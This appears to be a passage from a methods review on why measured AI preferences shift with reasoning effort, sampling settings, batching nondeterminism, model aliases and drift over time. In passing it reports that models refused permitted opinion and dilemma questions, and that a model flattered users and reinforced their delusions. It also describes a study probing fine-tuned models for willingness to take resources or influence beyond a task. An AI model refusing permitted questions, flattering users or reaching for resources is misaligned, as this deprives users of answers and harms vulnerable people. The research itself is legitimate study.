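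In a second example, Sonnet 5's label pull was +0.25 with thinking off and −0.11 at low effort when plus and minus signs stood for the answers. The model produced reasoning in less than 1% of low-effort requests, too few to explain the change unless those requests were concentrated in these prompts. Low effort and thinking off are therefore best treated as different test conditions, even when they seem the same from the visible output.

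### Which biases did reasoning reduce?

When models did reason at length, the largest biases in ordinary yes/no questions became much smaller. The contrast between the approve and oppose questions moved towards zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 4.5 had started at −0.91, so reasoning removed most of its lean towards "no".

Other biases responded less to reasoning effort. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort reduced the pull of the answer's position from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the pull of the words "yes" and "no". In GPT-5.4 mini, the contrast worsened from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then improved to +0.11 at high effort.

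The next table shows Huang's results when the letters A and B stood for the two verdicts. As before, positive verdict attachment means accepting what the question proposes, and a positive stance means favouring better consequences over the moral rule.

| Model and setting | Verdict attachment | Label pull | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | +0.04 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
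| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | +0.05 | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | +0.32 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | +0.22 | −0.04 | +0.08 |

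Reasoning nearly eliminated the pull of the letters in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5. The result for Sonnet 4.5 is less certain, because its figures without reasoning cover only 11 of the 18 dilemmas. With the digits 1 and 2, Sonnet 4.5's label pull fell only from −0.23 to −0.13, so the effect of reasoning depended partly on the labels.

Luna's verdict attachment fell by about half between no reasoning and high effort, and it fell similarly when the answer labels were digits, signs or Chinese words. Yet its contrast in ordinary yes/no questions stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three effort levels. Someone who measured only the contrast would have concluded that effort did not affect Luna's biases.

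Reasoning also changed the stance, which is the result a preference study would publish. Luna leaned towards the moral rule without reasoning and slightly towards the better consequences at high effort. The same reversal appeared with digits (−0.29 to +0.14) and with plus and minus signs (−0.20 to +0.08). The small positive values are uncertain because there were only 18 dilemmas, but the stance moved in the same direction with all three sets of labels. With the Chinese words, the stance was close to zero both without reasoning and at high effort.

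A change like this does not necessarily mean that the model now rates the options differently. Opus 5's stance in the A/B questions rose from +0.07 to +0.35, but its stance in the separate 0-to-10 and 0-to-100 ratings moved by only 0.06. Label pull could have hidden the preference in the first condition, as in the opening example. However, the stance also rose from +0.10 to +0.32 when the labels were digits, which had almost no label pull in either condition.

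More likely, reasoning made Opus 5 more decisive, so that a slight difference in the ratings produced the same verdict nearly every time. A lower temperature can have a similar effect on a direct answer. In both cases, the average choice can change even though the underlying ratings do not. Unlike temperature, reasoning effort also changed the biases themselves, by different amounts in different models, so no single correction factor could convert results from one effort level to another.

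### When a control is fixed or hidden

Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. In mid-2026, Huang left it at its default of 1 for the Claude and GPT models, and reports that the interfaces for reasoning models reject any other value. Huang set it explicitly only for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Providers can change these rules with a new model, so researchers should check the documentation for the exact model they use and record which settings they sent.

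A fixed temperature of 1 causes little trouble when measuring a preference in a direct answer. It is in the useful middle range of the opening example, and the average log-odds need no correction. The main drawback is that a researcher must send each prompt many times. The fixed setting also prevents exact replication of earlier studies that used temperature 0. A fair comparison with an older model therefore requires retesting that model at temperature 1, which is possible only while someone still offers it.

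An unknown temperature is a bigger problem because temperature affects the measured size of each preference. A claim that one model's preference for libraries is twice as strong as another's would be unreliable if either model's temperature were unknown. For direct answers, though, temperature does not affect which option has the higher average log-odds, and it cancels out of the ratio between two averages from the same model.

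An interface might also accept a temperature setting and then ignore it. This can be checked by sending a prompt with two nearly tied options many times at two temperatures. If the share of answers for each option does not change, the interface may be ignoring the setting. In the opening example, the model picks X when it is option A 94% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 67% at temperature 2, a difference that 100 answers at each setting would easily detect. The check needs a prompt on which the answers vary, because a very strong preference would look the same at both temperatures.

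Top-p, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw, can distort results even when the temperature is 1. With a threshold of 0.9, both labels remain and the model in the opening example picks X 58% of the time overall. With a threshold of 0.75, it always picks X when X is option A, because "A" alone reaches the threshold, and 35% of the time when X is option B, so the overall share rises to 68%. With a threshold of 0.6, the less likely label is discarded in both orders, so the model always picks option A and the share of X drops to 50%. An undisclosed threshold could therefore exaggerate a preference or hide it completely, and averaging the log-odds cannot correct either result because some of the shares are exactly 0% or 100%.

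Some providers let users set a seed, which fixes the sequence of random draws. This can make a sample easier to reproduce, but it does not change the probabilities from which the sample is drawn. Using the same seed for every repetition would defeat the purpose of repeated sampling, because the answers would tend to be identical.

Huang and colleagues, who studied airport preferences, avoided hosted closed models because the companies process the output in ways that could affect the measured distributions. Researchers can control the sampling in open-weight models, but relying on them limits which models they can study. For a closed model, researchers can at least report the requested settings, the provider's documented defaults and the number of reasoning tokens in each reply.

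## Identical requests that return different answers

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the replies should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

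The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 replies. The replies first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The other differences came later in the text.

### Sums that depend on other people's requests

Computers store the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the total of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the last 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

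Every token score results from a huge number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that replies vary because a graphics chip's many processing units finish in an unpredictable order. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit. The calculations that produce token scores don't normally depend on which unit finishes first.

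The order of the additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processing unit can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some units would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one sum between several units and then add the partial results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a researcher cannot see or control.

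### When a label flips

The rounding differences are small, so they change a greedy answer only when the two leading tokens have almost the same score. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how close the scores have to be in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They computed the model's top token at 32,640 positions, first running each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions, and in every case the two leading scores had differed by less than 0.05. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

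Two labels whose scores differ by 0.05 have probabilities of about 51% and 49% at temperature 1, so these flips affected only near-ties. But how close the scores must be for a flip depends on the number format. On another chip, the same model had no flips with 32-bit numbers, 45 with the 16-bit format float16, and 320 with bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. With bfloat16, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap between the leading scores were no larger than 0.375. A shift of that size could flip a choice that the model would make 59% of the time at temperature 1.

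Different answers to identical requests don't show that a model is indifferent between the options, because a bias toward one label can cancel a real preference when the options are in one order. When the order is reversed, the same model may give the same answer every time.

Larger models show similar flips. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. Batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the first point where two replies diverged.

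Batching can change any token in a reply, so longer replies are more likely to differ between identical requests. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a one-letter answer would change 0.5% of the time, while about 92% of replies with 500 tokens of reasoning would change somewhere. Many of these changes would affect only the wording, but some could lead to a different choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, because small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning.

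Token probabilities also vary when the top token stays the same. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each test 50 times on several open models and four types of chip. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly moved. For two labels, the softmax formula explains why. If the gap between their scores changes by a small amount δ, the probability changes by about

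P(1 − P)δ

A change of 0.1 in the gap therefore moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. With 100 sampled answers, the standard error at 50% is already 5 points, so batching would add little to it. A first-token readout has no sampling noise, so batching may be the main reason its results differ between identical requests.

### Keeping the order fixed

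Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels (the small programs that run on the chip) for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all add up many numbers. The new kernels, called batch-invariant, add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order makes the server slower. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a deterministic mode based on the same work has since been added to the model-serving software SGLang.

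Chu and colleagues reduce the computation needed by recalculating a token only when the two highest-scoring options are nearly tied. For two of their models, recalculating 15% and 19% of tokens made whole replies repeatable. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had more near ties and needed 49.5% of its tokens recalculated. A preference study with many close choices could also need frequent recalculation.

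Only the server's operator can use these remedies. A researcher who sends requests to a closed model can set a seed where the provider allows it, but the seed does not control the order of the additions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI promises only "(mostly) consistent output" with a fixed seed.

A check that uses texts of only one length can also miss the problem. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of 512 tokens, batching did not change the gap between the leading scores at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, it changed the gap at about 54% of positions in batches of 8 or 16, and at none in batches of 32.

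### Two tests with thresholds fixed in advance

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether hosted models repeat their answers. The models judged and ranked solutions to arithmetic problems, so the results apply to preferences only by inference. Preference studies also read labels and rankings from a model's output, so they are likely to have the same kinds of instability, but the amount may differ.

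The researchers planned to test whether a model can predict from a partly written solution whether the final answer will be right. Before collecting data, they set thresholds for how repeatable the judgements had to be. The judgements did not meet these thresholds in two separate campaigns, so the study never went ahead.

In the first campaign, Qwen3.7-Plus read part or all of a solution and answered "A" or "B" to say whether it was correct. The researchers ran the model at temperature 0 and used the label probabilities to rank four solutions to each problem. They repeated a tenth of the measurements during the same run and required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the original and repeated rankings. The median was 0.400, and 29 of 31 rankings had correlations below 0.90.

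The probabilities were stable, with a median change on repetition of 0.007, well within the limit of 0.03. But the four solutions were often too similar to rank, because only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions among the four. In the typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by about 3 parts in 10 billion, so even a tiny change could reverse their order.

In the second campaign, the model ranked ten solutions in a single reply. The researchers resent 100 requests at least 24 hours later, after checking that every byte was the same. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did. The model name and the other details recorded with the replies had not changed.

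### Swapping the meanings of A and B

Zhu and Zhang also found a large label effect. In an earlier version of the A/B test, they repeated some questions with the meanings of the letters swapped, so that "A" meant correct the first time and incorrect the second. The median correlation between the two rankings was −0.63, so the swap tended to reverse the ranking.

For the first campaign's main run, they therefore asked every question both ways. Let z₁ be the log-odds of the answer "correct" when "A" stands for it, and z₂ the log-odds when "B" does. Then

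signal = (z₁ + z₂)/2

mapping bias = (z₁ − z₂)/2

The signal is an average of log-odds, the same average used to recover a preference from answers in two orders. The mapping bias is the amount that the letter adds to the log-odds.

In 136 pairs of answers from the earlier version, the median bias was 0.25, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. In 5% of the pairs, the bias was at least 1.39 in either direction, which changes the odds by a factor of at least 4. Zhu and Zhang conclude that the bias was about as large as the range of the signal.

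The bias also depended on whether the solution being judged was correct, with a median of +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones. This breakdown was exploratory and covers a single model, but it suggests that methods such as PriDe may be wrong to assume that a label has the same effect on every question. Averaging the two answers to each question doesn't require that assumption. In the main run, the bias was just as strong (a median of 0.31), but averaging largely removed it from the results.

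### Waiting a day made no difference

Zhu and Zhang tested whether the next-day rankings differed because the company had changed the model overnight. They sent the same 100 ranking requests five times on each of two days. The median share of identical rankings was 0.805 between two rounds on the same day and 0.800 between rounds on different days. The earlier next-day result of 0.78 was within the range for rounds on the same day.

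About a fifth of the rankings changed when the researchers sent the same request again. This is the repeatability floor, the disagreement between identical requests when nothing else changes. A second experiment over five days gave almost the same result, with median agreement of 0.815 within a day and 0.810 between days. The floor varied from day to day, though, with agreement within a day ranging from 0.78 to 0.825. Nothing the researchers had recorded could have predicted which day would be least stable.

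A study that repeats its questions only after a long gap cannot separate random variation between identical requests from a change in the model. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), a forced-choice study of values in eight models, repeated some questions after three to four weeks and interprets low agreement as random instability, but a change in the model during those weeks could also lower agreement. Repeating the questions on the first day as well would help distinguish the two.

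### Four providers and their fingerprints

Zhu and Zhang then sent the ranking requests to models from four providers, again five times on each of two days. Some providers return a system fingerprint with each reply, a code meant to identify the configuration of the model and server.

| Provider | Model | Identical rankings, same day | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.879 | One constant value |
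| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.850 | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen | Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.775 | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Small | 0.740 | None |

Waiting a day made almost no difference with any of the four. The fingerprint did not predict whether the ranking would stay the same. For OpenAI, two replies with the same fingerprint contained the same ranking 85.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for two replies with different fingerprints. About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint never did. A fingerprint can still help researchers notice a change of configuration, but *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* points out that they cannot use it to restore an earlier one.

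Each company ran a different model, so the table does not show which company runs the most repeatable servers. A model that distinguishes the solutions more clearly will produce more stable rankings on the same server.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares providers that offer the same model. It identifies models by their one-token answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". The method scored a true match above a false one 97.1% of the time when the reference answers came from the same mix of providers, and 88.0% of the time when they came from a different provider. Most models were still recognisable after the change of provider, but it made their answers less similar to the reference answers.

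More repetitions would not necessarily average out such differences. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's text replies can reliably identify the serving software and type of hardware, even above temperature 0. Some numerical differences are therefore consistent within a system, and sending more requests to two providers would only estimate such a difference more precisely.

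### A private server under load

Even an open-weight model on a private server can return different answers to identical requests. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on vLLM, a program for serving models, with its batch-invariant mode switched on. When they sent one request at a time, 1.28% of repeated rankings disagreed. When eight other streams of requests ran at the same time, 10.75% disagreed, which is close to DeepSeek's 12%.

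These figures exclude replies with a malformed ranking. If such replies count as disagreements, as the researchers had specified in advance, the rate is 7.2% on the quiet server and 17.0% on the busy one, or 2.4 times as high. Load made the rankings less repeatable under both methods, but the size of the increase depends heavily on whether malformed replies are included.

Thinking Machines Lab had obtained 1,000 identical replies with batch-invariant kernels, but the kernels did not make replies identical on this server. Some part of the calculation must still have depended on the load. Both conditions used the batch-invariant mode, so comparing them cannot show how much it helped.

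Batching is a likely cause of the variation in hosted models, and Thinking Machines Lab considers it the main one. Zhu and Zhang are more cautious. On their private server, load could produce about as much disagreement as they found in hosted models, but outsiders cannot observe a provider's batches to confirm that batching is the cause there.

### Why full rankings magnify small differences

Exact agreement between rankings is a strict test, because ten solutions form 45 pairs and a reversal in any one of them makes the whole ranking count as different. In the next-day test, 78% of the full rankings matched, but 95% kept the same top solution and 98.6% of pairs kept the same order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap between neighbouring solutions.

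If each pair independently had a 98.6% chance of keeping its order, all 45 would keep their order about 53% of the time (0.986 to the power of 45). The observed 78% is higher because reversals tend to occur together in the same rankings.

Most of these changes cancel out in a simple choice share. Suppose a researcher asks for 1,000 choices between libraries and parks, then sends the same requests again, and 14 answers (1.4%) change. If each change is equally likely to favour either option, the share for libraries will typically move by about 0.4 percentage points. A test that required all 1,000 answers to match would almost certainly fail.

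Averaging several replies also makes rankings more stable. In a simulation based on the same-day results, Zhu and Zhang compared pairs of average rankings. The two rankings in a pair were identical 94% of the time when each averaged three replies, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine.

Averaging did not solve the problem in the first campaign, however. The researchers simulated a design that replaced the label probabilities with up to 748,000 sampled answers, and it failed the 0.90 threshold in all 500 attempts. In about a third of the groups, at least two solutions had exactly the same probability, so extra answers could not establish a true order between them. A list of 500 outcomes is also likely to contain many near ties, so an outcome's exact rank could change between identical runs even if its utility hardly changes.

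The same problem may affect Ajayi and colleagues' seven-step test, in which a single different answer could make a curve fail. Some of those failures may occur because identical requests return different answers, rather than because the model's preferences are incoherent.

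## New releases, moving aliases and drift under a fixed name

Suppose a model prefers the library to the park in March but prefers the park in September. The company may have released a new snapshot, and the researcher may have switched to it. The researcher may also have used an alias both times without knowing that the company had pointed it at a newer snapshot. Or the company may have kept the snapshot but changed the servers and software that run it. A new release usually comes with a new name, but the researcher's records look the same before and after an alias moves or a company changes its servers.

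### A release that stopped answering

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One task used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, asked at temperature 0.1. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them, and the June version answered 22.1%. When asked about the future importance of the United States, the March version answered that it would decline, while the June version replied that an AI has no personal opinions.

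Refusals can change a preference score even if no opinion changes. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 questions, half are on contentious topics. A model agrees with some group on 40% of the contentious questions and 70% of the others, so its agreement score is 55%. The next version has the same opinions but refuses 90% of the contentious questions and 10% of the others. Only 50 contentious answers and 450 others remain, so the agreement score rises to 67%.

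The June version of GPT-4 answered about 330 of the 1,506 questions, and these were not a random sample. A researcher could fairly compare the two versions only on questions both answered, and would learn nothing about the rest.

GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the 27%. Some of the rest could come from a change in label pull, because the researchers kept the multiple-choice format of the original survey benchmark.

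Two of their other tasks show how a new release can break a measurement that worked before. On coding problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed this extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%, so the unchanged parser had made an improvement look like a decline. The share of replies that followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets also fell, from 99.5% to 0.5%, because GPT-4 had started to capitalise the first letter. A strict parser in a preference study would have rejected almost all of the June answers.

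In the other task, GPT-4 was asked to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the numbers were prime, but the June version labelled nearly all of them composite. Its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to four. Without the instruction to reason, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the loss came from the June version answering without the requested reasoning. In a preference study, the same change would replace answers given after reasoning with direct answers, even though the prompt stayed the same.

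These snapshots are more than three years old, so their numbers are not estimates for current models. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) summarises two more recent studies that followed political answers over longer periods. Cen and colleagues (2025) questioned twelve models nearly every day during the 2024 US election campaign. Some answers shifted gradually and others changed in sudden steps, only some of which matched known updates. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found a small shift to the right, often at new releases, and more hedging over time. A researcher who discards hedged answers would face the same problem as with GPT-4's refusals.

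### An alias that reversed direction

Some aliases are meant to move to newer versions of a model. When Tu, Li and colleagues studied ChatGPT for *ChatLog* (2023), OpenAI documented gpt-3.5-turbo as a name that would always point to the latest version. They tracked changes in the model by sending the same 1,000 questions three times a day. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts that *ChatLog* reported on common benchmarks were below 5%.

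A much larger change appeared in 2025 under the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. The model Kimi K2 played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns. Graders looked for four positive behaviours in each reply, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, and four negative ones, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

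The researchers ran their tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those the SpiralBench project had collected in mid-August using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the alias produced roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

GPT-4o's alias showed about the same balance in both months, which helps to rule out some other explanations. Both models had the same simulated user and automated GPT-5 grader, so a change in the user or the grader would probably have affected GPT-4o's results too. The tenfold ratios are rough because there were only 14 conversations per model and early differences could grow over 20 turns, but a complete reversal is still hard to attribute to chance.

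The test measures behaviour in long conversations, so it does not show that forced-choice preferences under the same alias changed as much. But if a researcher had asked this alias about libraries and parks in August and again in October, the model name would have given them no reason to suspect a change.

An alias can also switch to a new snapshot in the middle of a study. If a researcher asks every question with the library first in one week and with the park first in the next, any change in answers caused by a new snapshot between the two weeks would look like an effect of order. Counterbalancing cannot remove this problem unless the researcher mixes both orders within each week.

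### The same name in June and August

A fixed name rules out a deliberate switch to another snapshot, but other parts of the service can still change. Huang found this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose name has no date but still refers to a single snapshot. Huang reports that Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. Anthropic also says there that the surrounding software, including the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens, can change and cause "minor differences".

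Huang compared matched yes/no questions from June and August 2026, 768 trials in all, with the same requested effort.

| Measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with reasoning at low effort | 59% | 0% |
| Length of reasoning at low effort | 279 characters | 0 characters |
| Effect of answer order, thinking off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Approve/oppose contrast, thinking off | −0.273 | −0.273 |

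The model had stopped reasoning on these questions at low effort. Huang could get it to reason again by requesting maximum effort, which still produced about 80% as much reasoning as in June. But the model then reasoned in every reply instead of 59% of them, so this was a new test condition, not a replacement for the old one.

The results with thinking off are more surprising, because a change in the amount of reasoning cannot explain them. The effect of answer order roughly halved in seven weeks, while the contrast between the approve and oppose questions stayed the same to three decimal places. A researcher who tracked only the contrast would have missed the change. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the estimate comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found reductions of 41% to 48%.

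The contrast may even have stayed the same because two changes cancelled out. In the yes/no experiments, the contrast is the sum of the pull of the words and the pull of their positions. If the order effect in the table were exactly the position pull, its reduction by 0.085 would mean that the pull towards the word "no" had grown by 0.085. Huang notes that these two order measures are related but not identical, so this is only a possibility.

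During the same period, Sonnet 4.6 also began to refuse the questions about the two veterinary dilemmas. Huang found no announcement of any of these changes and could not identify their cause. The requests also differed slightly between rounds, because both rounds used a command-line program that added the current date and its own version number to each request, where the model could see them. These additions seem unlikely to halve an order effect, but the comparison cannot rule that out.

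### Identical prompts, weeks apart

Huang also later resent byte-identical prompts to estimate how much answers ordinarily differ between dates. Claude models gave the same answer in 97.5% to 98.8% of cases after two to four weeks, and their average stance moved by at most 0.007 on a scale from −1 to +1. A GPT model gave the same answer in only 85.6% of cases, although only days had passed.

The lower figure does not show that the GPT model drifted more. If a model gives one of two answers with an unchanging probability p, two independent replies agree with probability

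p² + (1 − p)²

If a model picks one of two options with probability 99%, two independent answers agree about 98% of the time, but at 92% they agree only about 85% of the time. A model that answers less consistently can therefore have much lower agreement without any change over time. As in Zhu and Zhang's tests, a same-day repeat would have separated drift from ordinary instability.

Huang's main dataset cannot be used to separate changes over time from the effects of question format, because the formats were collected one after another. An early and a late answer usually differ in both format and date. For Gemini 3 Flash, 91.4% of the data come from June and July, while all the answers with the labels 1 and 2 come from a single batch in August. Comparing digits with letters in this model therefore also means comparing answers from different dates. Mixing the formats throughout the collection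 period would have avoided this problem.

### Text added on the way to the model

Developers often use models through command-line clients, programs that turn a model into a coding assistant. These clients add their own text to the user's prompt, and Huang intercepted the requests to measure how much. By default, the Claude client sends a 17,766-character software-engineering prompt, descriptions of 30 tools and about 5,500 characters about the user's computer. OpenAI's Codex client sends a 21,335-character prompt, a further 6,718-character message and eight tools. A one-sentence question about a library would be a tiny part of either request.

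Settings can reduce these additions but not remove them. Even at its minimum, the Claude client adds about 500 characters, and Codex adds about 1,072 tokens. The additions can also change when the user updates the client, so a researcher can record the right model name and still send a different prompt. Huang's main results avoid this problem, since the token counts are too low to include such text.

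Huang estimated the effect by comparing these results with earlier data from the clients. The share of replies with a valid answer differed by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, but by only 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. Haiku's contrast between the approve and oppose questions differed by 0.23, with about half due to the effect of the words and half to the effect of their positions. Gemini 3 Flash's stance on a dilemma differed by 0.335 on average, which is large on a scale from −1 to +1.

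However, the two datasets also come from different dates, so differences between them may reflect time rather than the client. Sonnet 4.6's order effect differed by 0.057 between the client data and the direct requests, but it also changed by 0.091 between the June and August rounds, which used the same client. Accounting for that change leaves a difference of 0.034 in the opposite direction, which is not distinguishable from zero.

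The provider can also add text to the prompt. When Huang set a reasoning budget for a Claude model, the input token count rose by exactly 29 on every matching prompt, although the requests differed only in the budget setting. These extra tokens might explain why Sonnet 4.6 answered the veterinary questions with a budget and refused them without one, even though it hardly reasoned either way.

A model's behaviour can differ in similar ways between a chat website and the API. OpenAI's documentation presented the API aliases that Kirgis and colleagues tested as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the alias as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the model behaved worse on the website. A preference measured through an API may therefore not match what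 chatbot users see, even if the company gives both versions of the model the same name.

### Thirty days of presidential scores

Vasilyev used consumer chat interfaces to measure how stable chatbots' judgments are for an ordinary user. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions of US presidents, from Barack Obama to Donald Trump's second term, on a scale from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. The configurations were Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort levels. Each scored the actions twice a day, with the list in a new random order every day.

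For two days that are d days apart, the drift is

drift(d) = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

with the average taken over all actions, runs and suitable pairs of days. Because the formula uses absolute differences, random variation alone makes it greater than zero. The drift therefore has to be compared with the difference between two runs on the same day.

| Comparison | Average difference in score |
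|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral: 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 (Mistral: about 1.0) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 (two Opus settings: 0.38) |

A chatbot's score usually changed less over 25 days than it differed from the score of another company's chatbot on the same day. The comparison is slightly biased towards showing change over time, because the lists were also in different orders on different days.

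Gradual change made up less than half of the 25-day difference. Two runs on the same day differed by at least 0.27 points on an eleven-point scale. Runs a day apart differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, which Vasilyev attributes mainly to the new order of the list, since a day of news can hardly change the assessment of an action from years ago. The remaining 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral.

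These averages don't show three sudden changes. Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September, most visibly renaming a menu option. Mistral's average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Its scores also moved closer to those of the other chatbots. Most of Mistral's large 25-day drift in the table comes from this change, so a monthly average would combine two different systems.

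Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed for six days and then changed back. On those days it gave August 2026 instead of January as the end of its training data, which suggests that users were receiving a different model or configuration. It also wrote longer comments and scored a set of 15 hypothetical reforms lower, at an average of 3.41 instead of 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed, and Sonnet 4.6 had also changed on only some measures.

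The two Opus 5 settings became more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. They gave a score of zero to 8% and 14% of the actions, compared with at most 2.5% at other times, and the average size of their scores fell from about 2.8 to 2.0. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev was still using Opus 5. The model's description of its training data stayed the same throughout, and Anthropic published no new version of the system prompt. Measurements of Opus 5 taken only on 14 September and 12 October would have missed the episode.

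Vasilyev found the unusual Opus days by looking at the scores, so a significance test on those days would be biased. A comparison of all days before the release with all days from it onwards still showed significant differences in 11 of 12 measures. None of these changes can be traced to the model weights, because the instructions, tools and choice of model behind a chat interface can also change. They are evidence that the system behind a product name can change, but weaker evidence about snapshots accessed through an API.

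### How large a difference can chance produce?

A claim of drift needs a null, the range of differences that would appear if nothing had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews earlier studies of deployed models, including Chen's, Kirgis's and M. Z. Naser's 2026 study of moral values across released editions of 14 models. According to Kaplan, none of these studies gives the smallest change it could detect. Chen and colleagues came closest by running each GPT-3.5 version twice.

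Kaplan tested a procedure on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He trained copies of each on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to change their behaviour. He then asked the copies 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would accept resources or influence beyond what a task required. He used a second model to classify each reply as a refusal or not, and the score was the percentage of refusals.

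Kaplan had every copy answer all the questions twice to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Across 40 model configurations, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The noise determines the smallest change that a study can reliably find. Kaplan calls this the minimum detectable drift and calculates it as

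minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the standard error of a difference between two dates is 2 points, the study can reliably detect changes of about 5.6 points. Using four times as many questions would halve this figure. Adding more wordings of the same 30 questions would help less, because answers to different wordings of a question tend to be correlated. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions to calculate the standard error.

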